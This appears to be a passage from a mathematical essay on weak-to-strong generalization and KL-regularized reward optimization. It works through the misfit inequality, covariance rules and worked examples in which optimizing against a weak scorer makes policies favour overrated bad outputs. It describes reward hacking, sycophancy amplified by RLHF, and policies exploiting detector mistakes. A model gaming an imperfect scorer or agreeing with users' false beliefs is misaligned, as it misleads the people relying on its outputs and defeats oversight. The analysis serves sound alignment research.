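A 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% before training and 74.7% after training on randomly chosen labels from a weak model that averaged 43.1%. With the selected labels it reached 80.9%, almost the same as the 81.2% it reached with correct labels. The misfit inequality does not predict this improvement, because the selected training inputs no longer have the same distribution as the test questions. The gain comes from information about which labels to trust, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues needed correct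 labels from another dataset to get that information. Their filter also worked less well when they moved it between task formats, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

### Inputs that the student generates

A language model can also write its own training inputs. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can learn efficiently this way. In their setup, each input is a list of d numbers representing a prompt and response. The true reward is a sum of terms, one for each task, and each term depends only on the input's position along one direction in d-dimensional space.

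The weak model has learned one of these tasks. Pretraining has given the student a much smaller subspace, with s dimensions, that contains the task's direction, but not the direction itself. At each step, the student draws an input from its pretrained distribution, which lies almost entirely in that subspace. The weak model scores the input, and the student updates its weights using a transformed version of the score.

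Theorem 1 states that after about s^(3/2) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, a fixed fraction of the student's neurons for the task point almost exactly in the right direction. A learner whose inputs are spread over the whole space needs at least on the order of d examples, whatever method it uses. Generating inputs in the relevant subspace therefore reduces the number of examples needed when s is small enough.

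In a simulation with d = 1024 and s = 128, student neurons that started with enough alignment reached an alignment of about 0.95 (1 is a perfect match) within 10,000 steps. Ordinary training on correct labels, with inputs spread over the whole space, had not converged after 20 million steps.

The theorem requires the weak model's average absolute error to be small over inputs spread across the whole space, and every neuron in the weak model to point almost exactly in the target direction. These two errors, and the share of generated inputs outside the subspace, can each be at most on the order of 1/√s, or about 9% when s = 128. The student's final alignment error can't fall below the largest of the three.

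The condition on individual neurons is needed because the student's training distribution differs from the one used to define the weak model's average error. A model can be accurate on average over a large space and still be wrong in a small part of it. But if all its neurons point in the target direction, its output depends only on an input's position along that direction. In Awano and Suzuki's model, this position has the same distribution in the subspace as in the whole space, so the weak model's error is the same in both. They note that if even one neuron is misaligned, this step no longer works and the theorem's bound fails.

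Their result concerns the direction of the student's neurons and does not establish whether the finished student predicts rewards more accurately than the weak model. The misfit inequality, which concerns prediction error, already applies to inputs that the student generates itself if those inputs come from a fixed distribution, the student is fitted on that distribution, and the usual assumptions hold there. In the two-input example, the refitted student would have the same gain and misfit if it had generated its training inputs itself.

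Training on self-generated inputs therefore does not by itself invalidate the guarantee. Awano and Suzuki's student draws its inputs from the same distribution throughout training, regardless of how the weak model scores them, whereas a policy trained to raise those scores changes its distribution with each update.

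## Reading reward optimization as a projection

We can treat the prompt as the input and the policy's whole distribution over outputs as its prediction, just as a classifier predicts a distribution over classes. Maximizing a weak score under a KL penalty is then a projection, and the misfit inequality carries over under the same assumptions as before. A change in the mix of inputs can break the inequality, as we saw earlier, but training on scores changes the policy's outputs while the prompts stay the same.

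### The penalized score as a distance

The exact solution given earlier, with probabilities proportional to the reference policy times exp(λw), assumes that the policy can take any form. Call it the *weak-ideal policy*. To see what happens when the policy can't take that form, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the score:

w = β log(weak-ideal / reference) + β log Z

Let π be any policy. Average both sides over the outputs of π and subtract the penalty, which is β times the average of log(π / reference). The reference policy cancels, leaving

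average weak score − β KL(π ‖ reference) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ weak-ideal)

The term β log Z is the same for every policy. So in any set of policies, the policy with the highest penalized score also has the smallest KL divergence to the weak-ideal policy.

The four-answer example confirms this. At λ = 0.2, the weak-ideal policy has an average weak score of 7.41 and a penalty of 0.62, so its penalized score is 6.79. The reference policy has an average weak score of 6 and no penalty. The difference of 0.79 equals the KL divergence from the reference policy to the weak-ideal one, 0.157, multiplied by β = 5.

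Korbak, Perez and Buckley's *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) used this equivalence to argue that RLHF approximates a probability distribution, with the reference policy as the prior and the scores as the evidence. More recent papers, including Zhang's *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), state the exact identity for every policy. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same objective applies whether the rewards are learned from human preferences or come from automatic checks of correctness.

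The trained policy is the first argument of this divergence, as Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem requires. In this one respect, reward optimization fits the theory better than ordinary classifier training does.

### The inequality for policies

The *target-ideal policy* has the same formula with g in place of w. It is what the same training would produce with a perfect scorer and no limits on the policy. Suppose that the available policies form a convex set, that the target-ideal policy belongs to it, and that training finds the member with the highest penalized weak score. The generalized Pythagorean inequality then gives

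KL(target-ideal ‖ trained) ≤ KL(target-ideal ‖ weak-ideal) − KL(trained ‖ weak-ideal)

with each term averaged over prompts. The last term is the misfit between policies. The trained policy is therefore closer to the target-ideal policy than the weak-ideal one is, by at least the misfit.

This follows directly from results about classifiers. Mulgund and Pabbaraju and Yao and colleagues both prove the inequality for any finite number of classes, and it applies here if we treat prompts as inputs and outputs as classes. Neither paper states it for reward optimization.

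For example, suppose a prompt has one good output and one bad one. The target-ideal policy gives the bad output 1% of the time, and the weak-ideal policy gives it 50% of the time. The developer can only produce policies that give it at most 10% of the time. These policies form a convex set, because any average of them also gives the bad output at most 10% of the time. Training raises the bad output's share to the 10% cap.

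The weak-ideal policy's error, KL(1% ‖ 50%), is 0.637, and the trained policy's error, KL(1% ‖ 10%), is 0.071, so the gain is 0.566. The misfit, KL(10% ‖ 50%), is 0.368. The gain is larger than the misfit because the cap blocks movement in only one direction, as it did for the student whose constants could not exceed 1.5.

The closest published case is *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), which studies models that agree with a user's false belief. The paper looks for the policy with the smallest KL divergence to the unconstrained RLHF solution among policies that agree no more often than the reference policy does. It proves that ordinary RLHF produces this policy if the developer subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of every agreeing response.

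Their proof contains an identity that makes the inequality easy to see. Let η be the penalty multiplied by λ. For any policy π,

KL(π ‖ weak-ideal) = KL(π ‖ trained) + KL(trained ‖ weak-ideal) + η × (trained policy's agreement rate − π's agreement rate)

When the constraint binds, the trained policy agrees as often as the rules permit, so the last term can't be negative for any permitted π. (The paper's text gives this term the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.) If the target-ideal policy is permitted, substituting it for π gives the inequality. In the capped example, moving from 50% to 10% requires η = log 9 ≈ 2.197. Multiplying η by the difference between 10% and 1% gives 0.198, which is exactly how much the gain exceeds the misfit.

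### Less misfit for better optimizers

Raising the cap shows where the guarantee comes from.

| Cap on the bad output | Trained policy's error | Gain | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| 10% | 0.071 | 0.566 | 0.368 |
| 25% | 0.243 | 0.394 | 0.131 |
| 50% or more | 0.637 | 0 | 0 |

At 50%, the developer can reach the weak-ideal policy, so the misfit and the gain are both zero. The weak scorer's preference for the bad output is the same in every row.

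The identity for the penalized score implies that the misfit is λ times the trained policy's shortfall from the best possible penalized weak score. Suppose the reference policy produces the bad output 5% of the time, λ is 1, and the weak scorer scores the good output 0 and the bad one 2.94. The best possible penalized score is then 0.642. The policy capped at 10% bad outputs gets 0.274, so the shortfall is 0.368, the same as the misfit.

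A large misfit between policies therefore means that the developer has maximized the weak score poorly. A more capable model, or better training, reduces the misfit and with it the guaranteed gain. Yao and colleagues note the same tension for students, whose training minimizes the disagreement that any gain depends on. But a student with good pretrained features was expected to be unable to reproduce the weak model's errors. It is harder to see why a strong language model would be unable to produce the outputs that a weak scorer wrongly prefers, since it can usually write a made-up citation as easily as a real one.

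A developer can impose a limit deliberately, but this takes knowledge that the weak scores don't contain. Shapira and colleagues need a detector that recognizes agreement with a false belief, and they warn that a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. The gain in the capped example likewise comes from the cap, which adds the correct information that the bad output should be rare. Shapira and colleagues also show why some correction is needed. They had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, and the agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

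The misfit is also hard to measure because it depends on Z, the average of exp(λw) over all of the reference policy's outputs. A developer can estimate Z from samples without any correct labels, but a few rare outputs with very high scores may account for most of its value. Zhang describes log Z as intractable and designs a training method that avoids computing it.

### Policies that a language model can represent

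The inequality also needs a convex set of policies, and the set that a neural network can represent isn't generally convex. The logistic head that did worse than its weak model also shows how the inequality can fail for policies without convexity, if we read its two inputs as prompts and its probabilities as the chance of giving a particular output. The trained policy ends up farther from the target-ideal policy than the weak-ideal policy is, even though the head could represent the target-ideal policy exactly.

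Mixtures fix this in principle, because a developer could train k policies and choose one at random for each response, which makes averages of policies available. But the error term in Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem for mixtures grows with the number of classes, which here is the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token responses, so the theorem gives no useful bound for mixtures of any practical size.

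Training may also miss the best available policy. Common RLHF algorithms optimize surrogates that only approximate the penalized score. Some newer methods instead fit the policy's log-probabilities to the scores by least squares. Zhang shows that this yields the weak-ideal policy if the model can represent it, but that in a restricted class the least-squares solution can differ from the projection. The misfit is positive only in a restricted class, so the two solutions may differ in just the cases where the inequality gives a nontrivial guarantee.

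In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) describe a further problem that can arise when the learner can query the probabilities of the policy it imitates. Their example has two candidate policies, one almost perfect and one poor. The poor policy often reaches a situation that the good one handles badly but almost never encounters. Several common methods compare the candidates on situations that past policies reached, so training that starts from the poor policy can stay there. Liu, Wei and Zimmert correct this by giving less weight to situations that a candidate would rarely reach itself.

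### The starting policy is not in the comparison

The inequality compares the trained policy with the weak-ideal policy, but a developer deciding whether to train at all wants a comparison with the reference policy.

In the capped example, let the reference policy again give the bad output 5% of the time. Its error is KL(1% ‖ 5%), or 0.025. Training raises the share to 10% and the error to 0.071, almost three times as high, so it would have been better to leave the reference policy alone. The inequality still holds, with a gain of 0.566, because the weak-ideal policy would have been much worse.

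The inequality also holds for every policy in the set, good or bad, with the same guaranteed amount. The trained policy is therefore closer than the weak-ideal policy to every member of the set, including the target-ideal policy and, if the set contains it, the reference policy. The misfit measures only how far the weak-ideal policy lies outside the set, so it cannot be used to identify the right member.

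In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) show how much the starting point can matter. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to match a weaker one with 1.5 billion, minimizing the KL divergence from the student to the teacher on the student's own outputs. This is the same kind of projection, with the weak model itself in place of the weak-ideal policy. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the student started at 56.7% and the teacher scored 51.3%. Training lowered the student's score to about 50%, which is close to the teacher's score but almost 7 points below where the student started.

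Feng and colleagues got a better result by changing the student's training signal. The teacher had been trained with reinforcement learning. Under the formula for an ideal policy, the log ratio of the teacher's new to old probabilities equals λ times its reward, up to a constant for each prompt. They used this log ratio as the student's reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the student's own starting policy, and the student rose to 63.1%. Here the projection starts from the stronger model, and the weak model contributes only the changes it learned.

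### The direction of the divergence

The identity for the penalized score holds for the target as well as for the weak scorer. Replacing w with g shows how much penalized true reward a policy loses compared with the target-ideal one:

lost reward = β KL(policy ‖ target-ideal)

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proves this as a lemma. The policy is the first argument of the lemma's divergence, whereas the target-ideal policy is the first argument in the inequality. In the capped example, both divergences are lower for the trained policy than for the weak-ideal policy, but this isn't always true.

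Suppose there are two equally common prompts, each with a good and a bad output, and the policy must give the bad output equally often on both. The target-ideal policy gives the bad output 1% of the time on both prompts. The weak-ideal policy gives it 1% of the time on the first prompt, where the scorer is right, and 99.9% of the time on the second. The projection averages the weak-ideal policy's log-odds across the two prompts, so the resulting policy gives the bad output 76% of the time on each.

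| | Weak-ideal policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of bad outputs | 50% | 76% |
| KL(target-ideal ‖ policy) | 3.39 | 1.36 |
| KL(policy ‖ target-ideal) | 2.30 | 2.95 |

The set of policies is convex and contains the target-ideal policy, and the gain of 2.03 equals the misfit, as the theorem requires. Yet the trained policy gives more bad outputs than the weak-ideal policy and loses more penalized reward. The weak-ideal policy has such a high divergence in the inequality because it almost never gives the good output on the second prompt. The trained policy gives that output 24% of the time, which greatly lowers the divergence, but it also gives many more bad outputs on the first prompt.

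Even a bound in the other direction would not show whether the outputs improve, since the lost reward includes the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, whose rewards are 1, ½ and 0. A student produces them 5%, 45% and 50% of the time, averaging 0.275, and its teacher produces them 30%, 5% and 65% of the time, averaging 0.325. A small training step that reduces the KL divergence from the student to this better teacher lowers the student's average reward, because it takes probability from the middle output and moves about four fifths of it to the worst one.

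## What disagreement measures once outputs are selected for high weak scores

A policy can move closer to an ideal policy in KL divergence while its outputs get worse, so we need to track the outputs themselves. This is easiest for a policy that can represent any distribution over outputs. Training such a policy on weak scores makes each output's probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(λw), where w is the output's weak score. We can then calculate how any average over the outputs changes as λ grows.

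### The covariance rule

Let f be a function of the output that doesn't depend on λ, and write E_λ[f] for its average over the outputs of the policy with selection strength λ. This average is a ratio of two averages over the reference policy:

E_λ[f] = E_0[f × exp(λw)] / E_0[exp(λw)]

Differentiating exp(λw) with respect to λ multiplies it by w, so the quotient rule gives

rate of change of E_λ[f] = E_λ[f × w] − E_λ[f] × E_λ[w]

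The right side is the covariance of f and w over the policy's current outputs, Cov_λ(f, w). It is positive when outputs with above-average weak scores tend to have above-average values of f, and negative when they tend to have below-average values.

If f is w, the covariance is the variance of the weak score, which can't be negative, so the mean weak score keeps rising as long as the policy produces outputs with different scores. If f is g, the covariance is the rate of change in mean true value, so the true value falls exactly when g and w are negatively correlated over the current outputs. For the misfit between the weak scorer and a fixed student scorer s, f is (s − w)², so the misfit changes at the rate Cov_λ((s − w)², w). The target doesn't appear in that expression, and the two covariances can have the same sign or opposite signs.

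The rule is a standard property of exponential reweighting. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) gives the rates for both true value and proxy value for a reweighted distribution of inputs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the point where the covariance reaches zero to set the selection strength.

With several prompts, we calculate the covariance for each prompt and then average, because training shifts probability between outputs for the same prompt but doesn't change the mix of prompts. A correlation calculated over all prompts together can therefore mislead. Suppose one prompt has two equally likely outputs with true values 0 and 1 and weak scores 1 and 0, and another has true values 10 and 11 and weak scores 11 and 10. The correlation over all four outputs is 0.98, because the prompt with the better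 outputs also has the higher weak scores. But on both prompts the worse output has the higher weak score, so any selection for high weak scores lowers the true value.

### A rare output with a high score

In the following example, the weak scorer is right about nearly everything the reference policy produces.

| Output | Reference probability | True value (g) | Weak score (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
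| B | 0.499 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | −2 | 3 |

Its only mistake is to overrate C by 5 points, and C appears once in a thousand outputs. Over the reference policy's outputs its squared error is 0.025 and its correlation with the target is 0.95. As selection gets stronger, the results are:

| λ | Share of C | Mean weak score | True value | Cov_λ(g, w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
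| 1 | 1.1% | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.63 | −0.39 |
| 3 | 43.5% | 1.84 | −0.33 | −1.46 |
| 4 | 85.4% | 2.71 | −1.57 | −0.75 |

If f is 1 on a single output and 0 on the others, the rule shows that the output's probability grows at a rate equal to its current probability times the amount by which its weak score exceeds the mean. At λ = 0 the mean is 0.5, so B and C become more likely and A becomes less likely. The true value rises at first because B is much more common than C, so its growth accounts for almost all of the change.

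C grows faster, however, because its score is further above the mean. At λ = 1.4, C still makes up only 2.6% of outputs, but the harm from its growth now cancels the benefit from B's, so the true value peaks at 0.73. Beyond λ = 1.84, the mean weak score exceeds 1 and B starts losing probability as well. From about λ = 2.25, the policy is worse than the reference policy.

The correlation between g and w falls accordingly, from 0.95 at λ = 0 to 0.49 at λ = 1, −0.67 at λ = 2 and −0.99 at λ = 4, although neither function changes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward by its correlation with the true reward under a base policy, and reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy does. By those definitions, the scorer here is a good proxy and the policy at λ = 3 is hacking it.

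The covariance is closer to zero at λ = 4 than at λ = 3, even though the policy is worse, because nearly every output is now C and little variation remains. A covariance near zero means that the true value has almost stopped changing, which can happen at a low value or a high one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a "benign" case in which a proxy loses its correlation with the goal while the goal reaches its maximum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

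### Why selection favours overrated outputs

Call w − g the *overrating* of an output. The weight that training gives an output then splits into two factors:

exp(λw) = exp(λg) × exp(λ × overrating)

One point of overrating raises an output's probability as much as one point of true value. C is 3 points worse than B, but the weak scorer overrates it by 5, so the ratio of C's probability to B's grows by a factor of exp(2λ).

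Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's worth, even when the bids are right on average. Similarly, a scorer that is unbiased over the reference policy's outputs tends to overrate the ones that training selects. By the covariance rule, average overrating grows whenever overrating is positively correlated with the weak score.

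The average true value can rise even as overrating grows. Suppose true values are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the weak scorer adds or subtracts 1 at random, independently of the true value. At λ = 1, average overrating has risen from 0 to 0.76, and the average true value has risen from 0.50 to 0.73. The mean weak score is 1.49, roughly double the average true value. When overrating is independent of true value, reweighting by exp(λw) keeps them independent. Cov_λ(g, w) is then the variance of g, which cannot be negative, so the average true value never falls as λ increases.

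Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a strong version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If true value and error are independent and light-tailed (extreme values are at least exponentially rare), and true value has no upper limit, then true value grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks to zero. With a heavy-tailed weak score, the average of exp(λw) is infinite for every positive λ, so the formula for the weak-ideal policy no longer gives a policy. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed, but they doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice.

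In the three-output example they are not independent, because the scorer's only overrated output is also the worst one. This may be common when a policy can produce outputs that look good for the same reason they are bad, such as made-up citations. But it is an assumption about the scorer's mistakes and doesn't follow from the scorer being weak.

The average score of a group of outputs can also wrongly predict whether selection makes that group more common. Shapira and colleagues show that, when selection is mild, a behaviour becomes more common if responses with it score higher on average than responses without it. Under stronger selection, the change depends on the average of exp(λw) in each group, which a few very high scores can dominate. For example, suppose every response that corrects a user's mistake scores 0.5, while 99% of the responses that agree with the mistake score 0 and the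 other 1% score 5, for an average of 0.05. At λ = 0.5 the policy agrees with the mistake less often than the reference policy does, but at λ = 1 it agrees more often.

Making the overrated output C rarer delays the problem but doesn't remove it, because the selection strength λ needed for C to overtake B grows only with the logarithm of C's rarity. C overtakes B when exp(2λ) reaches the ratio of their reference probabilities, which is 499 here, so λ = 3.1 is enough. If C were a million times rarer, the weak scorer's squared error over reference outputs would also be a million times smaller, but C would still overtake B at λ = 10.

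*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar model. One good output has a true value of 0 and many bad outputs have a true value of −1, but an automated judge scores the bad ones higher by a margin γ. If the reference policy produces bad outputs with total probability ε, the judge's squared error is ε(1 + γ)², which is small when ε is small. The policy still concentrates on the bad outputs as λ grows, and they make up half of its outputs once λ reaches log((1 − ε)/ε)/γ. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, the squared error is 0.004, and half of the policy's outputs are bad at λ = 6.9.

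Selection can also happen without training. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest weak score. In the three-output example, this gives a true value of 0.97 at n = 8, which is higher than the penalized policy achieves at any λ. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so the result would be the same if C scored 1.1 instead of 3. But C is still chosen whenever it appears among the n outputs, which becomes more likely as n grows, so the true value falls to 0.71 at n = 100 and −0.90 at n = 1,000.

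### Misfit and true value come apart

Now suppose the developer also has a student scorer and uses it only to measure disagreement with the weak scorer. The policy still trains on the weak scores, so the student doesn't affect it.

A student whose predictions equal g gives the same scores as the weak scorer on A and B and differs by 5 on C, so its misfit is 25 times C's share of the outputs. Its prediction gain is the same number, because the student makes no errors and the gain is therefore the weak scorer's whole error. A student that copies w has zero misfit and zero prediction gain.

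| λ | True value of the policy | Misfit and gain, student that knows g | Misfit and gain, student that copies w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.33 | 10.9 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.57 | 21.4 | 0 |

For the student that knows g, misfit measures prediction gain perfectly at every λ, as expected from Charikar and colleagues' theorem. The gain grows more than 800-fold because the weak scorer does so badly on the outputs that the policy now favours. The student judges those outputs better than the weak scorer does, but this does not improve the policy that produces them. For the student that copies w, misfit is zero throughout, and the policy gets worse by the same amount.

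High misfit is not a reliable sign that the policy has got worse, although the first student's results might suggest it is. Suppose C is worth 8 instead of −2 and the student knows this new target. The weak scorer now underrates C by 5, so the squared disagreement on C is still 25. The policy, the misfit and the prediction gain are unchanged at every λ, but the true value at λ = 4 is now 7.0.

Squared disagreement doesn't show whether the selected outputs are better or worse than their weak scores suggest, which is what matters here. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) splits the disagreement between a weak and a student reward estimate into the squared difference of their means, their variances and their covariance. At λ = 4 with the original target, the mean is 2.71 for the weak scorer and −1.57 for the student, and the squared difference between them accounts for 18.2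 of the 21.4 in squared disagreement. With the new target, the student's mean is 7.0, which is 4.27 above the weak scorer's instead of 4.27 below, so the squared difference is still 18.2.

Misfit can also fall as the policy gets worse. A student that scores A at 1 and otherwise copies the weak scorer starts with a misfit of 0.5. By λ = 4 the misfit has dropped to 0.003, only because the policy has almost stopped producing A.

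Some disagreement has no effect on the policy. Adding 10 to every weak score for a prompt leaves the policy unchanged, because the extra factor of exp(10λ) cancels when we normalize the probabilities. But a student that had copied the old scores would now have a misfit of 100. This matters for reward models trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, since *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that such comparisons leave a constant for each prompt undetermined.

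### Which steps of the proof still apply

Selection changes the distribution of outputs, so it affects Charikar and colleagues' proof as any other distribution shift would. The gain still equals the misfit plus twice the cross term, but the cross term can be negative if the student was fitted to the reference policy's outputs.

Refitting the student to the selected outputs restores the guarantee. To see how useful the guarantee then is, suppose the student can produce any multiple of the target, so its scores for A, B and C are 0, k and −2k for some number k. This class is convex and contains the target at k = 1. For each λ, we fit k to the weak scores by least squares over the policy's current outputs.

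| λ | Fitted k | Weak error | Student error | Misfit and gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.025 | 0.0002 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.015 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 2.20 | 0.67 | 1.53 |
| 3 | −0.91 | 10.9 | 8.3 | 2.57 |
| 4 | −1.40 | 21.4 | 20.5 | 0.86 |

Every assumption of the theorem holds in every row, and the gain equals the misfit each time. At λ = 0 the student nearly recovers the target. At λ = 4 it scores B at −1.4 and C at 2.8, so it ranks the outputs backwards, because it was trained on outputs that are mostly C, labelled by a scorer that scores C highly. The student is still slightly more accurate than the weak scorer, which is all the theorem guarantees. Its misfit rises until λ = 3 and then drops, while the true value of the policy falls throughout the second half of the table.

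The proof also doesn't address the quality of a policy's outputs. The weak error, the student error and the misfit all compare functions over one shared set of outputs. A change in true value instead compares the target's average over two different sets, and the two scorers affect it only through which outputs are selected. To guarantee an improvement, a proof would need to control the average of Cov_λ(g, w) from the reference policy up to the chosen λ. Showing that the cross term E[(g − s)(s − w)] is nonnegative doesn't do that.

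The inequality for policies doesn't help either. In the three-output example, training reaches the weak-ideal policy exactly, so the guaranteed gain and the misfit between policies are both zero at every λ, even though the outputs go from good to bad as λ changes.

### The case for mild selection

Training on the weak scores initially raised the true value from 0.50 to 0.73, and the value stayed above 0.50 until λ = 2.25. Developers use a KL penalty to limit λ, so the collapse at λ = 4 is not evidence that they should never optimize against a weak scorer.

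The early improvement also follows from a general condition. At λ = 0 the covariance satisfies

Cov_0(g, w) ≥ Var(g) − √(Var(g) × Var(w − g))

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It is therefore positive whenever the scorer's error, apart from any constant offset, has a smaller variance than the true value does. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, prove a more general version for a reward built from several imperfect scorers. They conclude that a sufficiently accurate combination raises the true reward when λ is small enough, even if the scorers lack some of the information needed to predict it. In the three-output example, the bound guarantees an initial rate of at least 0.18, and the actual rate is 0.24.

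The judge's error has to be small relative to the variation in true value, not just small in absolute terms. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' model, the judge's squared error can be as small as we like, but almost all outputs have the same true value, and the judge gets the one difference between them backwards. Its correlation with the target is −1, so the true value falls as soon as optimization against its score begins. A weak scorer is most likely to help when the reference policy's outputs vary widely in quality and the scorer can detect most of that variation.

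A developer also can't use the condition to work out how small λ must be. In the three-output example, the best λ is 1.4 if C is worth −2, but if C is worth 8, stronger selection always helps. The weak scores are the same in both cases, and so is the misfit of a student that has learned the target. A rule that stops training at a fixed level of misfit will therefore be wrong in at least one of them. This is why Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best λ requires a sample of outputs with true scores, or scores from a much better judge.

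They also present a proof that, as selection gets stronger, the true value either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The theorem as stated is too general, because it allows any bounded true reward. If it held, a developer who saw the true value start to fall would know that stronger selection would only lower it further. But suppose we add a fourth output to the example, with a reference probability of one in a billion, a true value of 1 and a weak score of 5. The true value still peaks near λ = 1.4 and falls to −1.56 at λ = 4, then recovers to 0.70 at λ = 8 as the new output displaces C. Guaranteeing a single turn requires a further assumption about how true value varies with the weak score, for instance that it only rises up to some score and only falls after it.

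A developer could try to predict the effect before training. Shapira and colleagues and Sargood and colleagues both give an exact formula for the total change in true value:

true value at λ − true value at 0 = Cov_0(g, exp(λw)) / E_0[exp(λw)]

Every term on the right is an average over the reference policy, so in principle a correctly labeled sample of its outputs is enough. But at λ = 4, the factor exp(λw) is about 163,000 for C and 55 for B, and a sample of 100 reference outputs has a 90% chance of containing no C. The weak scorer would then look perfect, and the developer would predict a true value of about 0.98 when it is actually −1.57.

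## How much true value can be lost

A developer who can't predict a policy's true value may still be able to put a lower bound on it, using the policy's mean weak score, the weak scorer's error on reference outputs, and a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy.

### A bound from the density ratio

An output's *density ratio*, r, is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. In the three-output example at λ = 3, the new policy produces the overrated output C 43.5% of the time and the reference policy 0.1% of the time, so C's density ratio is 435. To average any quantity over the new policy's outputs, we can multiply it by r and average over the reference policy's outputs. For the overrating w − g, this gives

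mean weak score − true value = E_0[r × (w − g)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Write E, without brackets, for the weak scorer's squared error on reference outputs, E_0[(w − g)²]. Then

true value ≥ mean weak score − √(E_0[r²] × E)

The average of r over reference outputs is 1, so E_0[r²] is 1 plus the variance of r. That variance is the *chi-squared divergence*, χ², and the bound becomes

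true value ≥ mean weak score − √((1 + χ²) × E)

In the three-output example, E is 0.025.

| λ | 1 + χ² | Mean weak score | Lower bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 1.07 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 190 | 1.84 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 730 | 2.71 | −1.57 | −1.57 |

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds with equality when overrating is proportional to the density ratio. The two are nearly proportional in the last two rows, because the only overrated output is also the only one with a large density ratio.

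The same argument gives an upper bound, with a plus sign before the square root. At λ = 4 this bound is 6.98, which is the true value if C is worth 8 instead of −2. Squaring the error removes its sign, so the bound covers both cases, and a developer can't use it to tell which one applies.

A developer who knew E could choose λ by maximizing the lower bound. In this example the bound peaks near λ = 1.6, where the true value is 0.72, compared with 0.73 at the best λ. But estimating E requires correct labels, and a labelled sample that happened to contain no C would give an estimate of zero.

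To compare the policy with the reference policy, we can replace r with r − 1 in the derivation:

gain in true value ≥ gain in mean weak score − √(χ² × variance of w − g)

At λ = 1, this guarantees a gain of 0.17, and the actual gain is 0.20. A constant error in the weak scores no longer matters, because it doesn't affect the variance.

The bound weakens quickly as the policy changes. The factor 1 + χ² is the average density ratio over the new policy's outputs, and the KL divergence is the average of that ratio's logarithm, so 1 + χ² is at least e^KL. With a KL divergence of 10, the factor is at least 22,000, and a squared error of only 0.01 then allows a loss of almost 15 points. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) similarly uses a χ² coefficient to multiply a reward model's training error when the policy's outputs differ from the training data.

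### Low test error and high regret

The χ² bound applies to a policy whose density ratios we know. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) asked what a reward model's test error guarantees before anyone has trained a policy against it. They measure the outcome by *regret*, which is how far the policy falls short of the best possible policy, as a fraction of the difference between the best and worst policies. They measure test error as the average absolute error divided by the range of the true reward.

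They call a data distribution *safe* for a given error ε and regret L if every reward model with an error of at most ε on it leads to a regret below L, no matter which of that model's optimal policies training finds. Otherwise, the distribution is unsafe.

Their positive result is that any distribution that gives every possible input some probability is safe if ε is small enough. For a single prompt, let a be the truly best output and b the one with the highest weak score. Since b scores at least as high as a, it can be worse than a by at most the sum of the errors on the two outputs. If every output has a probability of at least p in the data, that sum is at most ε/p times the reward range, so the distribution is safe if ε is below p × L. Their Proposition 3.2 extends this to tasks with many steps, and they show that its limit on ε is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

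The condition is hard to meet when p is small. In the three-output example, the average absolute error is 0.005 points, or 0.0017 of the reward range, but C's probability is only 0.001. The condition therefore fails for every L, and a policy that maximizes the weak score without a penalty produces C every time. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the rarest two-token response has a probability of at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so ε would have to be even smaller.

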